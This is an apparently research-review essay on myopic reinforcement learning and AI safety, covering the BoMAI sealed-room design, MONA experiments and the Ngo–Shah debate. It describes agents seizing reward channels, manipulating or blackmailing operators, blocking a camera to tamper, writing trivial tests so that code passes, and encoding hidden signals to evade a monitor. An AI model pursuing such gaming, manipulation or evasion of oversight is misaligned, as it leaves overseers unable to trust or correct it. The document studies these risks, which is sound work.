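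Data on other activities matters much less for a plan the agent has never tried. When an action had never occurred in the records, Jiang and colleagues' agent assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of moving to any state. Under that assumption, a sequence of untried actions is equally likely to end in any state, so the agent's model contains no plan to seize reward at any horizon. More data from ordinary work wouldn't change this if it never included the relevant actions. But it could lead the designers to lengthen the horizon, so the agent might already be planning far ahead when it first learned from a text or an accident how its reward channel worked.

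The agent's first plan would probably be unreliable. In the running example, a plan needs a 90% chance of success. If it has 20 independent steps that must all work, each must succeed about 99.5% of the time. An agent that overestimates those chances may attempt a seizure that fails, which gives the operators a warning.

An agent that replans after every step can correct many of its errors. It can take early steps that look like ordinary work, observe what happens and improve its model before going further. It can't do this for steps that would alert the operators, so its predictions about those steps have to be right the first time.

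## Ending the episode before seizure can pay

A short horizon, unlike a limit on search, could in principle restrain an agent of any ability. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an idealized agent around this idea, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). They argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and knew how to take over its reward.

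### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a text on a screen, and the operator enters a text and a reward between 0 and 1 in reply. An *episode* lasts m steps. At step j, counting from 0, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{m-1}\right],$$

the expected reward in the rest of the present episode. It doesn't discount, and rewards from later episodes don't enter the sum.

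When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. An operator must start the next episode from inside the room, which locks the door again.

In Cohen and colleagues' design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block radio signals. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the apparatus. They consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but dismiss the idea because a person blocks only about one every few years. They put the cost of the design within the budget of a nation or a large company.

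The agent inside is extremely capable. It considers a vast set of possible models of the world, picks the one most probable given its experience, and finds the best policy for the episode under that model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. These episodes become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. BoMAI needs too much computation to run in practice.

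Their argument that BoMAI would not seek power has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all of the episode's rewards.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't help it get more of the reward it is maximizing.

In the running example, this means all the reward from a seizure comes after step m, where it adds nothing to V. But BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so if a greatly harmful action and a harmless one earn the same reward in the room, it chooses between them arbitrarily. A takeover is unlikely to happen this way, since it requires many particular steps in a row and BoMAI has no incentive to combine them.

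### The same horizon without the room

The second step of the argument depends on the walls. Suppose the same agent has episodes of 1,000 steps but runs on an ordinary networked computer, with r = 0.9 and b = 0.8. Any seizure plan that is sure to succeed and takes fewer than 500 preparatory steps then earns more than ordinary work. A plan with 100 preparatory steps earns 980 in an episode, compared with 900 for work. If the agent takes ten steps a second, it can issue 1,000 commands in the 100 seconds an episode lasts, which may be too short a time for a person to notice anything.

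The agent would also want to guard the channel for the rest of the episode. In the 100-step plan, seizure is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the channel is below about 1 in 4,750 per step, so the agent has a reason to shut people out until step 1,000. After that it no longer needs its defenses, but has no reason to remove them.

Whether a short horizon is safe therefore depends on what the agent can reach within it. The sealed room leaves very little within the agent's reach, whether m is ten or ten thousand. But the room isn't enough by itself either, because an agent that also counted rewards from later episodes could persuade the operator to carry out the early steps of a seizure once the operator had left the room.

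*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the design to two variants that need the sealed room for the same reason. In one, two agents debate a yes-or-no question. One earns reward if the operator decides on yes, and the other if the decision is no. Without the room, either agent would gain by seizing enough power to settle the debate in its own favor, but with it, both lose if the door opens early.

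The other variant tries to make the operator better at predicting events. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters a probability for it. The agent's score depends on how well that probability matches what happens. Cohen and colleagues write that without the room, this agent would have an incentive to gain arbitrary power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

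### The operator is inside the room

BoMAI can reach the operator, who types in its reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the design, Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that the design offers no guarantee about what happens to the operator. The design rules out only goals that concern the outside world.

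The two disagreed about how bad this would be. Wei Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that, if the episodes and BoMAI's answers were long enough, its best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it. For example, it might persuade the operator of a worldview that called for great generosity toward the AI. The operator might then spread the idea after leaving the room, and Wei Dai worried that a sufficiently persuasive bad idea could permanently limit what humanity achieves.

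Cohen expected hacking the operator to be quite hard compared with other tasks. He accepted that BoMAI might make its operator devoted to it, but argued that it would gain nothing by making that devotion dangerous outside the room. He also thought a catastrophe was unlikely to arise by accident. If operators came out hypnotized, people could change the setup, such as by adding a second operator who watches the first and can end the episode. Wei Dai replied that patching one form of manipulation after another also raises the chance that people eventually run into a catastrophic one.

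Cohen's reply seems right about deliberate seizure but is weaker on side effects, because a conviction strong enough to produce maximum reward throughout the episode might well outlast it.

Another commenter thought the design was safe because the operator was easy to manipulate. An agent that can get full reward by manipulating one person, the commenter reasoned, has no need to attempt anything harder. On this view, an operator who is hard to fool makes BoMAI more dangerous, because BoMAI may then look for a way through the walls. Cohen disagreed, saying BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". He accepted that the setup would not be safe if a superintelligent agent could get past the door.

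Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high reward, and it would have no incentive to cancel the threat afterward. They think the threat would hardly be credible, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. This assumes that the operator can tell which later actions would help carry out the threat.

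### When the agent thinks the reward can still change

Even if the room is secure, the argument works only if BoMAI's model of the world also represents it as secure. BoMAI learns this model from experience, and the model could go wrong at the third step of the argument, because the episode's rewards are stored in a computer's memory and somebody could still change them after the door opens.

As with Cohen's box and camera models, two models fit BoMAI's experience equally well until somebody tampers with the reward. Its reward could be the number that the operator gives or the number that the computer ends up storing. An agent that believes the second model might trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that eventually changes the memory cell that holds the reward. The agent would again have a reason to influence the outside world, even though its objective still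 covers only one episode.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the *prior*, the weight BoMAI gives each model before seeing any evidence. They represent every model as a simple computing machine that alternates between two phases. During an episode, the machine reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can use only ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything.

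An accurate model of the room can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and compute later what happened there. A model in which this episode's reward depends on what the operator does next must still output that reward during the episode, so it has to simulate those later events in the limited memory. The prior penalizes this memory use by multiplying a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every memory cell the model uses.

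If the second model needs 100 more cells than the first and the prior otherwise treats them alike, then at β = 1/2 the second model's starting weight is about 10^30 times smaller. The two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI experiences, so evidence never changes that ratio.

The argument relies on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption. They call a model *benign* if its rewards for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.

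This is plausible, since simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. But a model could perhaps save memory by being very slightly wrong about the room, and use the freed memory for a crude rule about what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues assume, without proving it, that this can't happen when the errors are small enough.

Cohen and colleagues do offer some preliminary evidence. For ten standard control tasks, they compared the number of variables that describe the environment with the size of the smallest neural network among the better-performing agents. Larger environments generally went with larger networks. The simplest task had 2 variables and a network 20 units wide, while the two largest had 24 variables and networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. Those two tasks are an easy and a hard version of the same walking problem, so difficulty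 mattered as well as size. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison mainly to show that the assumption is testable. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to the case of a room inside a world.

The 2021 paper keeps the assumption but changes how it measures memory. The earlier version counted only memory cells, so a machine could have stored facts about the outside world in its internal states without adding to the count. Cohen and colleagues treat each doubling of the number of states as one more cell. They also give a complete formula for the prior and prove that it has finite entropy, which the earlier results had assumed.

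### Why the guarantee has no date

With the assumption in place, the main safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode onward, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign}\right] = 1.$$

The proof uses the fact that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about the results of BoMAI's own policy. By assumption, any model that accurate uses more memory than the true model unless it is benign. With a small enough β, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one, so it eventually chooses only benign models.

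The theorem gives no bound on when that happens, and Cohen didn't have one when asked in the forum discussion. Until then, BoMAI may choose a harmful model any finite number of times, and one successful seizure could be enough. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, so it doesn't cover what happens after an early mistake of the kind the prior is supposed to prevent.

Making β smaller strengthens the eventual guarantee but can delay it. Suppose an accurate model needs 100 more cells than a crude one and assigns twice the probability to what happens in each episode. The accurate model catches up after 100 episodes at β = 1/2, and after 665 at β = 1/100. Until then, BoMAI acts on the crude model, which the assumption does not cover.

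A myopic agent can be dangerous if its model is wrong. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that is meant to imitate people one step at a time. It sees someone buy paperclips, infers that people acquire them, and starts converting the universe into paperclips.

Cohen and colleagues suspect, on informal grounds, that BoMAI would be unambitious for its entire life. BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could reinforce this by opening the door early in some episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to form elaborate plans there. This is reassuring about plans that need the door open during the episode. It helps less if BoMAI believes that someone could alter the stored rewards later, because a model that includes this possibility also predicts zero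 reward after the door opens until someone actually tampers with the record.

### What a short episode can't teach

The operator has to judge and reward BoMAI's work without leaving the room. BoMAI therefore learns to give answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only as far as the operator can recognize a correct answer. If BoMAI proposes a treatment that takes five years to test, or a business plan that needs customers, the operator has to base the reward on how good the proposal looks, before seeing whether it works.

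The rule about the door can also distort BoMAI's answers. Wei Dai imagined asking BoMAI whether a set of symptoms needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so sends the operator out of the room, which ends the episode. With 100 steps left at 0.9 each, BoMAI would lose 90 points of reward by answering honestly, so it says no. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, which removes the incentive to keep the operator inside, and Cohen agreed that this would work. The operator would still have to judge the answer before acting on it.

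Cohen proposed getting around the limit by running many episodes. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and come back knowing more about why it failed. Over time the researcher would become harder to convince of a bad idea. The people do the long-term planning, and BoMAI contributes one persuasive suggestion at a time.

This is slower than letting an agent run its own experiments, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that anyone who relied on such a system would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter expected the owners to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. Cohen answered that operators would not remove the measures if they believed that doing so would wipe out humanity. That depends on the owners sharing this belief, which years of safe episodes might weaken.

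## Experiments that lengthen the optimization horizon

BoMAI needs too much computation to run, so nobody can observe how its behavior would change if its episodes grew longer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a related question with agents they could train. They varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which a training method passes later rewards back to earlier actions, and checked whether the agent started tampering with its reward.

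The concern is *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. A chatbot can do this in a single reply by flattering the user. *Multi-step* reward hacking takes at least two actions that earn the high reward only in combination. A plan to seize reward is multi-step because its early steps lead to high reward only if the later ones follow. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because an early action can undermine the checks on a later one or lead to situations that no human judge has seen before.

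### Training one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward in the episode. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) gives it credit only for what arrives at the same step. In state s_i, the agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right].$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward from the environment and r^A is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research project, but must not base the estimate on what happened after the action.

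A MONA agent can therefore work toward distant goals, as long as the overseer understands why each step helps. Suppose an agent asks for access rights that it could use much later to seize its reward. Ordinary training reinforces the request if reward later rises, whatever the reason. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expects it to help with the job, so the overseer doesn't have to recognize the danger. In the running example, the agent gives up r − b at each preparatory step, so ordinary work is better unless approval makes up the difference. If the agent gives up nothing by preparing (b = r), MONA gives it no reason either to prepare or to avoid preparing.

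Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about these incentives using a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. An agent has a *control incentive* on some quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. It has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through the quantity, to something it is maximizing. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward of the episode, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state that its action produces, and the reward and approval for that step.

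The agent can still gain by manipulating the approval, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a trained agent might still pursue a multi-step plan for some other reason.

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In the *M-step* version, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\gamma^j r^I_{i+j} + r^A_{i+M-1}\right],$$

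where the subscripts are step numbers. MONA is the case M = 1, and when M covers the whole episode the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. (The paper prints the sum with one more step, but its experiments count M this way.) M therefore acts as a fixed horizon.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond an action's window still influence that action indirectly. They shape how the agent learns to act at later steps, and those later actions affect what the earlier one can earn within its window. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict but think it is probably more benign than optimizing over the whole episode.

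### An agent that can block the camera

Their main test of longer horizons is *Camera Dropbox*, a grid world based on a toy model that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. An agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row toward the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode lasts up to 50 steps but ends early if the camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push the other into the hole undetected and then push in the blocking box too. Since 50 steps subtract only 0.5, pushing in two boxes always earns more reward than pushing in one.

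To see how the horizon matters, suppose the boxes stand side by side just above the bottom row, in the two middle columns, with the agent directly above the right-hand box. Assume that only boxes block the camera's view. The agent can do the job in five moves, earning 0.95, by pushing the right-hand box down, walking around to its right side, and pushing it left twice.

Tampering takes 11 moves and earns 1.89. The agent pushes the same box down, where it blocks the camera, and uses four moves to get the other box into the hole by way of the left-hand column. It then spends four moves walking around to the right of the blocking box and two pushing it in. The table shows what an agent without any approval would do if, before each move, it recalculated the best course over the next M moves.

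| M | Behavior from this position |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Sees no reward, so it has no reason to prefer any move |
| 5 to 8 | Scores once, as intended |
| 9 or 10 | Sets out to score once, but may switch to tampering on the way |
| 11 or more | Tampers from the start |

At M = 9, the agent can't foresee the second reward from where it starts. But the five-move solution leaves the right-hand box next to the hole after four moves, where it already blocks the camera. From there, the agent can score twice in nine moves, so it turns back for the other box instead of making the fifth move. There is another honest five-move route, and an agent that happened to take it would not tamper. Farquhar and colleagues explain that an agent that looks M steps ahead can carry out a hack longer than M steps if the early part also earns reward within its horizon, because the agent completes the setup by accident.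 They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning.

The actual experiment used value iteration, the method from the earlier four-step example, which makes repeated passes over every state. Stopping after M passes gives an agent with an optimization horizon of M. The experiment covered every M from 1 to 50 and recorded how often the agent put no box, one box or two boxes into the hole across different starting positions.

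To simulate a good overseer, the experiment used the best policy for a reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. The approval for a state was the total reward this policy would still receive from there. With this approval, the agent did not learn to tamper at M = 1, but it blocked the camera more often as M grew. Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. As M rose, it first failed, then solved the task as intended, and then tampered.

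Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval, as if the overseer were less reliable. Each move closer to the goal raises a state's true value by only 0.01, so a good move and a bad one often differ by 0.02. If the noise on each state has a standard deviation of 0.3, the better of two such states gets the higher approval only about 52% of the time, so a one-step agent moves almost at random. A longer horizon lets the agent include the actual reward of 1 in its calculation, which is much harder for noise to outweigh.

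With noisier approval, the agent therefore needs a longer horizon to do its job. Even when the noise was large, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon at which the agent performed well without tampering. But very noisy approval from the overseer led to more tampering than no approval at all.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how hard it was to tamper. On larger grids, both the intended solution and tampering needed longer horizons, but the overall pattern was the same. Another version used four partly transparent boxes, and the agent had to line up one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before tampering appeared. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a finite horizon must exceed some multiple of the preparation time before seizure is worthwhile. In a real task, though, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack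 takes, and Farquhar and colleagues say that designers will have to make a conservative estimate.

A longer horizon can lead to less reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the second and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these totals to explain why they can't prove in general that a shorter horizon rules out particular hacks.

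### The same result with a neural network

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with a neural network trained by PPO. To apply MONA, they split each recorded episode into single steps and added the approval to each step's reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Scores once, as intended | Tampers | Fails |
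|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked here only because the approval steered the agent away from ever trying to block the camera. They started training from a policy that blocked the camera in every episode, and MONA trained this out in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behavior from scratch. Since this agent was already tampering, MONA must have stopped it by changing its incentives.

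### Two tasks for language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. On both tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first step.

In the programming task, the model reads a problem, writes ten tests for it, then writes code that has to pass them. Another language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. This rating counts for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passes, and the reward falls by 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer because it had already learned to solve such problems well, which would have left little room for improvement in training.

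After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. Later the agent settled on code that returned a constant. It earned high measured reward but did badly on separate tests that it had not written. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The difference held on average over ten runs of each method.

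A trivial test that is correct gets full marks from the rater, so the agent loses no reward at the first step by choosing one, as with preparation when b = r. MONA therefore only stopped rewarding the agent for how easily it later passed trivial tests, without discouraging them. Both agents tried such tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them.

In the other task, the model summarizes a loan application, then decides whether to accept it after reading only that summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.4. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary.

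Both agents kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary agent scored higher than should have been possible without information about nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through tone. One Welsh applicant's expenses were slightly below her income, and the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality, to English, the agent instead wrote that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agent's reward but had no effect on that of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

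The monitor mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training.

Two-step tasks provide little evidence about how a language model would behave over hundreds of steps. But they show that a model can learn from later reward to set up a hack in advance, even when a monitor checks the first step and finds nothing wrong.

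### What approval may depend on

MONA lost its advantage when Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from outcomes. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still influence the copy. It learned to write summaries whose tone made the copy's decisions depend on the applicant's nationality, even though the summaries didn't state it.

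They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The action may look more useful than it is |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The forecast may include reward from a hack without saying so |
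| The overseer finishes the task and reports the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator can pay |
| The overseer uses the real final reward | The method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The language-model experiments used the second method. A prediction market would be more accurate, but that accuracy can be a drawback here. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it was good.

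Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from small learned models. One model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, another estimated the chance that it belonged to tampering, and the difference between the two served as the approval. The best version never tampered, but it did the job in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has had little chance to learn how to score with two, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval would prevent tampering by a competent agent.

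### How much fits into one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent can pass its tests by writing code that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. This takes no preparation, so shortening the horizon doesn't reduce the incentive to do it.

The size of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps. A step might be one line of dialogue, one request to a website or a complete computer program. If an agent can write and run a program in one step, that program might copy files, change permissions and alter the record of rewards before the agent's next turn. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and well below the size at which it could cause unacceptable harm. They add that this may severely restrict systems far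 more capable than people, and that the extent of the restriction is unknown.

Requiring the overseer to understand every step also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent. Suppose the agent is rewarded at each step for choosing the action that would be best if an expert took over afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent earns at least as much as the expert in every state.

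In 2025, MONA's designers did not recommend it for the AI systems of the time and thought developers should rely on better monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become less reliable if developers also trained agents against it. Suppose an agent earning money online discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training on the scanner's results may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would give the agent no incentive to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make its action look more useful to the overseer.

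### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Farquhar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued against myopic training in general in 2020. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied to him at length.

Ngo's practical objection was that judging actions in advance is much harder than recognizing good results. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for who had won. He thought the program would have taken years or decades longer to develop if they had needed to know the merit of every move before training it. Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on an action, and that leaving the prediction to an untrusted agent is worse. He hoped that methods such as debate between AI systems would help people enough to make the overseer more capable than the agent.

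Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch the whole episode before rating each action. Ngo answered that this would bring back the original problem, because if a series of actions manipulates the overseer into admiring the final result, the overseer will approve of every action in the series. The loan experiment with outcome-based approval supports Ngo's answer, and the MONA paper rules out such approval.

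Ngo also argued that looking only one step ahead doesn't make training safe in itself. For any approval function A, he defined the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the state that follows. The subtracted term cancels the value that the next state will bring, so an agent that maximizes R over the long run ranks actions exactly as A does. Whatever myopic training on A encourages, ordinary training on R encourages too.

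One of the MONA theorems shows that a one-step agent also becomes optimal for the observed reward if the approval equals the value of the best policy for that reward. In Camera Dropbox, such an agent would block the camera at M = 1. The one-step agent in that experiment behaved well because its approval came from an honest policy.

Shah accepted that such a reward exists but saw no reason to use it, since the agent would have to work out again what the overseer had already told it. He thought the important difference was that a small human error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan score highest, whereas a small error in judging single actions probably won't. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo thought that a person who watched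 as closely could correct a reward function just as well.

On tampering, Ngo agreed that if an agent could raise its own feedback at certain steps, ordinary training would teach it to seek out those steps and myopic training mostly wouldn't. But he doubted this would happen often. He argued that an agent trying things at random is unlikely to find a way to rewrite its training code, so one that does probably already wanted to, and training should prevent that desire from forming. This argument is plausible for well-protected code but less convincing for evaluations that the agent helps to produce, since the language model in the programming task learned to weaken its own tests within a few hundred training steps.

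Ngo's last argument was that an agent could manipulate its overseer. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and imagining the propaganda may sway them. An overseer who can't predict in that much detail is safe from this, but also can't judge other detailed plans, such as one for the bolts a rocket will need months later. Both men thought their underlying disagreement was about whether people can judge an action without predicting its results. Shah believed they can, at least when the overseer is more capable than the agent.

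Farquhar and colleagues accept, as a limit of MONA, that training an agent one step at a time doesn't make it think one step at a time. To predict which action will win approval, an agent may have to reason about consequences far in the future, as the overseer does. If training gives a model something like a character of its own, the model may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

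## What future a trained agent cares about

If a trained model can pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged, the optimization horizon alone doesn't determine how far ahead the model will look. What it comes to care about also depends on any other process that selects among versions of the model, on how the model reasons, and on where it thinks its episode ends.

### A game against one's past self

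Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained to be myopic stay that way. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected one step ago | −1/2 | −1 |
| It cooperated one step ago | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the present step, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. But cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperation resembles preparation in the running example because the agent gives up a little reward now to gain more later, so a designer who wants a myopic agent should hope it defects.

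Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, at γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained at γ = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. The copying step ranked learners by their reward at the end of each interval, when a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector −1/2. It therefore favored cooperators, even though defecting would have earned more reward at every step. Larger populations and shorter intervals produced more cooperation.

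Cooperation appeared even when the copying happened after every step, so that the procedure had no longer period to optimize over. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 on its first defection, so the procedure copies it over another learner, which also earns 1/2 the first time it defects. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and within a few more steps copies of the cooperators replace the defectors. A learner that defects now has usually defected before, which lowers its current reward, so comparing learners favors good past actions even when the comparison covers a single step.

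Krueger and colleagues tested these two explanations separately. When they replaced the copying with an outer learner that maximized total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. To test the effect of past actions alone, they used Q-learning, which at γ = 0 estimates the average reward each action has earned. When defecting has the higher average, the agent defects several times in a row. The first defection earns 1/2 and the rest earn −1/2, which lowers the average again. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and some runs still showed this after 50,000 steps. For this result, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting for −1/2 and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

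Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains nothing over its rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although populations of ten learners with copying after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

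Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, where a program predicted which news articles users would click and its recommendations gradually changed both the users' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users faster and ultimately changed their interests more. When programs of equal accuracy were compared, this training caused extra change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, apparently because weaker programs couldn't influence users this way. Context swapping made no noticeable difference to the drift, perhaps because the copies of the environment diverged and came to need different predictions.

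These learners are tiny, and the effect depends on a particular kind of selection. But developers also run a slow outer loop when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that performs best over a month. This selection favors any versions that do better because of what they set up in earlier weeks, whatever γ the training used.

### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

An agent might also act for the sake of later steps because of how it reasons. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own thinking is myopic. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the essay, nobody has yet worked out exactly what myopic cognition is.

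One of its examples has a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that wants only the current episode's reward seems to have reason to press, since pressing adds 1 whatever the agent in the previous episode did. Now suppose it knows that the previous agent reasoned much as it does, and let q be the probability that the two make the same choice. It should then expect 1 − 10q if it presses and −10(1 − q) if it refrains, so refraining looks better once q is above 0.55. If the two are certain to choose alike, it should expect 0 from refraining and −9 from pressing.

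The agent still gives the next episode no weight. It refrains because it takes its own choice as evidence about an earlier choice that affects its reward now. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, the agent would press. An agent that reasons from such evidence would pass up a quick gain that harmed its successors. Tampering that alerted the operators could produce such a gain.

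*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents on a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against copies of itself and never doubts which step it is at. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent that follows it can foresee doing worse on many problems than agents that follow other theories, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.

Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect even without copies. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent acting after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step expects to lose by pressing, since it breaks even at exactly 10% (1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0). A short horizon therefore makes behavior predictable only if the agent knows which step it is on.

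Training can also favor a long-term goal directly. *Two concepts of an episode* considers a company that rewards a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. The model might learn to pursue the immediate reward. But if the company judges actions well enough, the policy that earns the most reward might be one that aims at long-term profit. That goal would concern outcomes too late to affect the training, even though the training encouraged it. The same could happen under MONA, because its overseer approves of actions for their distant effects.

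### Where the agent thinks its episode ends

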